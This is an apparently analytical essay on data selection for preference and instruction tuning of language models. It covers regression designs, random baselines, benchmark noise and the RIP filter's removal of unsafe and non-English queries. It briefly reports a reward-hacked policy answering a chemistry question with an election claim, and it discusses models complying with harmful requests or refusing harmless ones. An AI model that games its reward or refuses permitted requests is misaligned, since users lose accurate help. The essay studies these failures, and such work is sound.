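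Removing one cluster at a time is an inefficient way to use the runs. With 20 clusters and 200 runs, the developer would have nine or ten runs for each reduced set and for the full set, and the standard error of each cluster's effect would be about 0.46 points. It is better to train each run on a random half of the clusters and fit a regression:

score = constant + Σ (effect of cluster j, if the run includes it) + noise.

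Every run now provides information about every cluster, and the standard error falls to about 0.15 points. The regression estimates the effect of adding a cluster to a random half of the others. To estimate the effect of adding it to nearly all the others, the developer can include each cluster in 90% of the runs, which raises the standard error to about 0.25 points.

To test a predictor, the developer would record its average prediction for each cluster before the runs, then compare these averages with the measured effects. With 20 clusters, a correlation must reach about 0.44 to be statistically significant, so the test would detect a good predictor but could easily miss a weak one. The test also would not show whether the predictor can rank queries within a cluster, where much of the variation lies.

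A small change to the design would test that too. The developer splits each cluster into halves with higher and lower predictions, and treats the 40 halves as separate groups in the regression. The difference between the two halves, averaged over the 20 clusters, has a standard error of about 0.05 points. At the average rate from the RIP experiment, each half would add about 0.7 points, so the test would clearly detect a difference of even a fifth of that amount.

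The 200 runs would take far more compute than the selection they are meant to improve, unless the developer used a small model and short runs. The results would then apply to a larger model only as far as a query's value for the small model predicts its value for the larger one. The developer could check this with a few runs of the larger model on the clusters with the highest and lowest measured effects.

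## Testing a selection rule and checking what it removes

Most developers can't afford 200 training runs to measure the value of each cluster, so they usually test a whole selection rule at once. They train one model on the queries the rule selected and another on a comparison set, then compare the two models on a benchmark. The result depends heavily on the comparison set, and the benchmark score may not show the effect of losing the queries that the rule removed.

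### A fair comparison

Suppose a rule keeps 5,000 of 20,000 queries, and the model trained on them beats the model trained on all 20,000. With 64 queries per batch, one pass through the data takes about 78 steps for the first model and 313 for the second. The first model may be better only because it trained for fewer steps. To find out, the developer can train on a random 5,000 queries for the same 78 steps. The best learning rate may also vary with the length of training, so each set needs its own tuning. Each needs the same number of attempts, because the best of several results is partly luck. If repeated runs vary with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of nine equally good settings will look about 1.5 points better than average.

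A fair test also has to count the responses generated for scoring. A rule like RIP needs many responses to every query in the pool, enough to train on all 20,000 queries. If training on the selected queries beats training on a random 5,000, the rule picks better queries than chance. To justify generating all those responses, the selected queries also have to beat the full set.

Training on queries filtered by RIP gave better results than training on the same number of unfiltered queries. In an appendix, Yu and colleagues describe taking more queries from WildChat until 20,000 had passed the filter. Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct reached a length-controlled AlpacaEval score of 58.5 when trained on these, compared with 48.4 when trained on 20,000 unfiltered queries.

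The final judge should be independent of the reward model that made the selection, because a policy can learn to score well on one reward model without improving in any other way. Reading some of the responses also helps. In an example from Oh and colleagues, a policy trained with a weak reward model responded to a question about naphthalene with a claim about an election.

### How much of a difference is noise

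A win rate near 50% on AlpacaEval 2's 805 questions has a standard error of about 1.8 points, or √(0.5 × 0.5 / 805). This is approximate because the judge gives probabilities instead of plain wins and the length correction changes the calculation. If two models answered separate sets of 805 questions, the difference between their win rates would have a standard error of 2.5 points, so a lead would have to be nearly 5 points to be significant at the 5% level.

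In practice both models answer the same questions, so a paired analysis can be more precise. Suppose model A wins on 403 questions and model B wins on 427, which gives B a lead of 3.0 points. Questions that both models win or both lose don't affect this lead, so its precision depends on how many questions only one model wins.

| Questions with different results | Only B wins | Only A wins | Standard error of the lead | Lead divided by its standard error |
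|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 212 | 188 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| 200 | 112 | 88 | 1.8 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 62 | 38 | 1.2 | 2.4 |

The lead is significant only in the last row. This calculation needs the result for every question, so a reader can't do it with only the two win rates.

Pairing doesn't remove the variation between training runs. Oh and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to judge harmlessness in six sets of three runs. Within each set, the win rates had a standard deviation between 1.0 and 5.2 points, typically about 3. With a standard deviation of 3 points, the difference between two single runs of the same recipe has a standard deviation of about 4 points. These policies wrote new responses throughout training, so DPO on stored pairs may vary less. Averaging over several runs reduces this noise but doesn't remove the error from having only 805 questions. A lead of one or two points from single runs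 is therefore weak evidence for a selection rule.

### Random selection in instruction tuning

Researchers have tested random baselines more in supervised fine-tuning (also called instruction tuning) than in preference training. In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) trained LLaMA-7B on subsets of four datasets in over 60 configurations, and no selection rule consistently beat random subsets across their benchmarks. The DEITA rule did beat them on AlpacaEval in every configuration, but that test used only 300 of the benchmark's questions, which gives a standard error of nearly 3 points. On one dataset, the Cherry rule was the best with a budget of 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000, so a small pilot can lead to choosing the wrong rule.

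Selection can also cost more than it saves. Diddee and Ippolito estimate that applying the Cherry selection method to the 52,000 examples in the Alpaca dataset costs $111, while training on all of them costs about $16.

In *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning*, Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger test. They trained Llama 2 7B on 326,000 examples selected from the 5.8 million in the unfiltered data behind Ai2's Tulu 2 models. Their best method, RDS+, represents each example by the model's hidden states and picks the examples closest to samples from the target tests. The table shows the average over seven tests and three of the individual scores. SQuAD tests reading comprehension in English, and TydiQA tests question answering in several languages.

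| Selection method | Average | AlpacaEval | SQuAD | TydiQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 44.5 | 33.9 | 81.5 | 55.3 |
| Random, equal numbers from each source | 47.5 | 43.2 | 87.9 | 50.7 |
| Highest perplexity | 36.6 | 5.6 | 80.3 | 49.4 |
| Instruction-following difficulty | 35.7 | 57.4 | 17.0 | 39.5 |
| RDS+ | 50.9 | 45.6 | 89.0 | 56.3 |

The random scores are averages of three runs and the others come from single runs, but the largest gaps between scores are too wide for this to matter much. Only RDS+ and one other embedding method beat the balanced random sample on average. For the same total compute, random sampling gave better results than RDS+ unless the developer selected about 326,000 examples or more.

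*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz and colleagues, 2026) also studied methods that select data for a particular test, with budgets from 500 to 10,000 examples. Random subsets were often weaker at small budgets but matched or beat many popular methods as the budget grew. The researchers point out that papers often omit the model's score before training. In some of their settings, even the strongest methods did not improve on that score.

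Random selection may perform well because it keeps the pool's mix of examples, while ranking by difficulty may pick examples from a few narrow regions. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested this with five difficulty measures on three sets of multiple-choice questions. They clustered each dataset and measured how much each subset's distribution over the clusters differed from the full dataset's. Random subsets always had the smallest difference, and larger differences went with lower accuracy, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.90. These correlations probably overstate the effect because they combine subsets of different sizes. Because it is smaller, a 1% subset will tend to match the pool less closely than a 75% subset and also give lower accuracy.

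Their clearest case uses 50,000 examples from the *Tulu 3* fine-tuning data. When trained on the 500 examples for which the model's confidence had varied most during earlier training, OLMo 2 7B scored 7.5 on BBH, a set of reasoning problems, compared with 47.4 for a random 500. With 2,500 examples, the same rule scored 49.7 and random selection 48.8, so a narrow selection seems riskiest when very few examples are selected.

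Pandia and colleagues also tried selecting one example per cluster, from as many clusters as the budget allowed. On MMLU, a broad knowledge test, this method beat random selection by an average of 0.9 points across five budgets. On HumanEval, a coding test, it scored 4.7 points lower than random selection with 5% of the data and 3.8 points higher with 10%.

Random subsets don't always do well. In *Importance-Aware Data Selection for Efficient LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), LLaMA-7B always did worse when trained on a random 1 to 15% of Alpaca than on the full set, while the paper's own selection method did better.

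The argument about coverage should also apply to preference training, because a rule that ranks queries by a single score can pick a narrow set there too. The rankings of particular methods may not carry over, because instruction tuning teaches a model to imitate one response, while DPO also depends on the rejected one. In the RIP experiments, filters designed for instruction tuning gave no gain on AlpacaEval. The direct evidence on preferences is mixed. Random selection usually did at least as well as the active rule that Oh and colleagues tested, but queries with high preference variance did better than randomly chosen ones in all eight of Guo and colleagues' comparisons.

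Most of these experiments use models of about 7 or 8 billion parameters. RIP's results extend to 70 billion, and ByteDance's Pre-PPO experiments to about 150 billion. Oh and colleagues leave open whether random selection would be as competitive above 70 billion. Newer models may also respond differently from older ones of the same size. When Nayak and colleagues repeated their experiments with newer models, closeness to the target test predicted test performance less consistently.

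### When the training set resembles the benchmark

A filter can raise a benchmark score by changing the mix of tasks in the training set, without picking better queries of any one kind. In the table above, selecting by instruction-following difficulty gave an AlpacaEval score 14 points above the balanced random sample and a SQuAD score 71 points below it. A developer who tested only on AlpacaEval would have chosen this rule. Ivison and colleagues attribute the pattern to the sources the rule tends to select, because training on data from GPT models tends to raise AlpacaEval scores.

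They also deliberately selected data to resemble a benchmark. From the unfiltered data behind *Tulu 3*, they picked 939,000 examples close to the queries in Arena-Hard and trained Llama 3.1 8B on them. The model scored 84.5 on AlpacaEval, compared with 72.4 for a balanced random sample, but the average over all seven tests fell from 74.7 to 67.3. With the Tulu 2 data, the same target had raised the average from 47.5 to 50.4. Selecting for Arena-Hard raised the score on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, with both pools, but the effect on other skills depended on the pool.

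In other comparisons, how selection methods ranked also depended on the benchmark. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) reports that selecting by instruction-following difficulty scores higher than DEITA on AlpacaEval 2 but lower on BBH. Diddee and Ippolito compared AlpacaEval with IFEval, which checks whether responses follow exact instructions. Across selection methods, scores on the two benchmarks were weakly correlated at the smallest budget and almost negatively correlated at a larger one.

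A selection rule that favors queries resembling a benchmark is useful if the benchmark resembles what users will ask, but a developer may wrongly conclude that the rule finds queries that are good for everything. One way to check is to train one model on the filtered set and another on a random set with the same mix. For example, if the filter raises the share of writing requests from 20% to 45%, the random set would also have 45% writing requests, and the same spread of response lengths as the filtered set. If the two models score the same, a simple quota would have given the same gain.

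This check would be especially useful for RIP, because its length measure favours queries that call for long answers. WildBench takes its tasks from WildChat, so it may favour models trained on WildChat queries over models trained on other data. The comparison between filtered and unfiltered WildChat queries is fairer, because both models would share any such advantage.

### Unsafe queries

RIP also removed nearly every query that might call for a refusal. Yu and colleagues had GPT-4 and Llama 3.1-405B each answer every query three times, and labelled a query unsafe if any of the six answers was a refusal on safety grounds. By this definition, 12.27% of the 20,000 WildChat queries (about 2,450) were unsafe, compared with 0.00% of the 4,538 that passed RIP. If unsafe queries had passed as often as the others, about 560 of those 4,538 would have been unsafe.

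Filtering by the rejected response's reward or length alone removes nearly all unsafe queries, leaving 0.04% and 0.02% respectively. Filtering by the reward gap alone leaves 8.07%. Yu and colleagues explain that the rejected response to an unsafe query is typically short and has a low reward, as a refusal would.

The label covers both harmful and harmless queries. One user may ask how to break into a neighbour's flat, and another how to open their own front door after losing the key. A cautious model might refuse both. A developer would normally want to train the policy to refuse the first and help with the second, but the filter removes both.

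Keeping these queries could still do harm if the labels are wrong. The reward model in the RIP experiments had no explicit safety criteria. If it scores a refusal below an answer that explains how to break in, the refusal becomes the rejected response, and DPO trains the policy to comply. Removing the query prevents this but leaves the policy without an example of when to refuse. The filtered set could therefore produce a safer model than the unfiltered set, but a less safe one than correctly labelled data would.

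Yu and colleagues suggest that filtering might improve safety, but they report no safety tests and call for future work to include them. A useful test needs both harmful requests and harmless ones that look similar, since a policy that refuses everything would get a perfect score on the harmful requests alone. The test also has to be fairly large. If the policy complies with none of 300 harmful requests, its true compliance rate on such requests could still be as high as 1%.

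### Rare users and other languages

Some people are missing from a chat log before any filter runs. WildChat's users had to agree to have their conversations published, so someone with a question about a medical problem or an employer's contract had a good reason not to take part. Before applying RIP, Yu and colleagues also dropped every query WildChat had marked as non-English, so their results don't show how RIP treats other languages.

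Chalkidis describes clear Western biases in current models and warns of a "flattening effect" that could reduce cultural pluralism. He also found limited information on how annotators' backgrounds might influence their labels. His survey covers what developers disclose, so it can't show how much of the bias comes from query selection.

When Ivison and colleagues selected *Tulu 3* data to resemble Arena-Hard, the score on the multilingual TydiQA test was 49.4, compared with 68.8 for the balanced random sample. The score on SQuAD, which is in English, fell by about as much, from 87.4 to 66.3. Both tests ask for short answers, so the selection may have made the model less likely to give them, rather than worse at other languages.

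A filter can remove most of the queries in a less common language even if language isn't one of its criteria. Suppose 5% of a pool is in Swahili, and the reward model scores Swahili responses one standard deviation lower than English ones. A filter that keeps everything above the overall median will keep about 52% of the English queries and 17% of the Swahili ones, so Swahili's share falls from 5% of the pool to 1.7% of the training set. The lower scores may be due more to the reward model being less accurate on Swahili than to the quality of the queries.

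Developers can check for this by comparing how often each group passes. If a filter keeps 23% of a pool and the pool contains 100 Swahili queries, about 23 of them should pass, give or take 4. If only 10 do, chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and a Swahili speaker should read some of the rejected queries.

### Quotas, separate pools and normalized scores

The simplest remedy is a quota, which reserves part of the training set for each group. Ivison and colleagues' balanced random samples apply quotas by data source. Taking equal numbers from each source raised the average score by 3.0 points with the Tulu 2 data but only 0.1 with the Tulu 3 data, where large changes in individual skills almost cancelled out. Coding rose from 76.4 to 87.2, while school mathematics fell from 81.2 to 76.0.

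The multilingual score fell with both pools, by 4.6 and 2.3 points. A quota by source therefore doesn't necessarily protect speakers of other languages. The developer has to set the quota for the group that needs protection, which requires labels for language, topic or type of user.

The developer could also normalize scores within each group. In the Swahili example, this means comparing Swahili queries only with one another and keeping the top half, so their share would stay at 5%. Shen and colleagues' Pre-PPO normalizes scores by type of task before selecting, but the gain they report is for the whole method, not for normalization alone. Normalizing corrects for a reward model that scores one group too low on average. It doesn't help if the model can't rank Swahili responses at all, because selection within Swahili would then be close to random.

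Unsafe queries probably need a separate pool, because a general reward model may prefer the wrong response. The developer could use RIP for ordinary requests and select safety queries with different criteria and labels. Yu and colleagues similarly propose applying RIP with a reward model built only for safety, but they don't test it.

A developer who doesn't know which groups need protection can fill part of the training set at random. *Train on Validation (ToV)* (2025) compares training only on the highest-scoring examples with training on a set that is half top-scoring and half random. The mixed set's test loss was lower in three of five instruction-tuning setups and higher in the other two. With a budget of 5,000 queries, the random half would include about 25 from a group that makes up 1% of the pool, even if the selection rule rejected the whole group.
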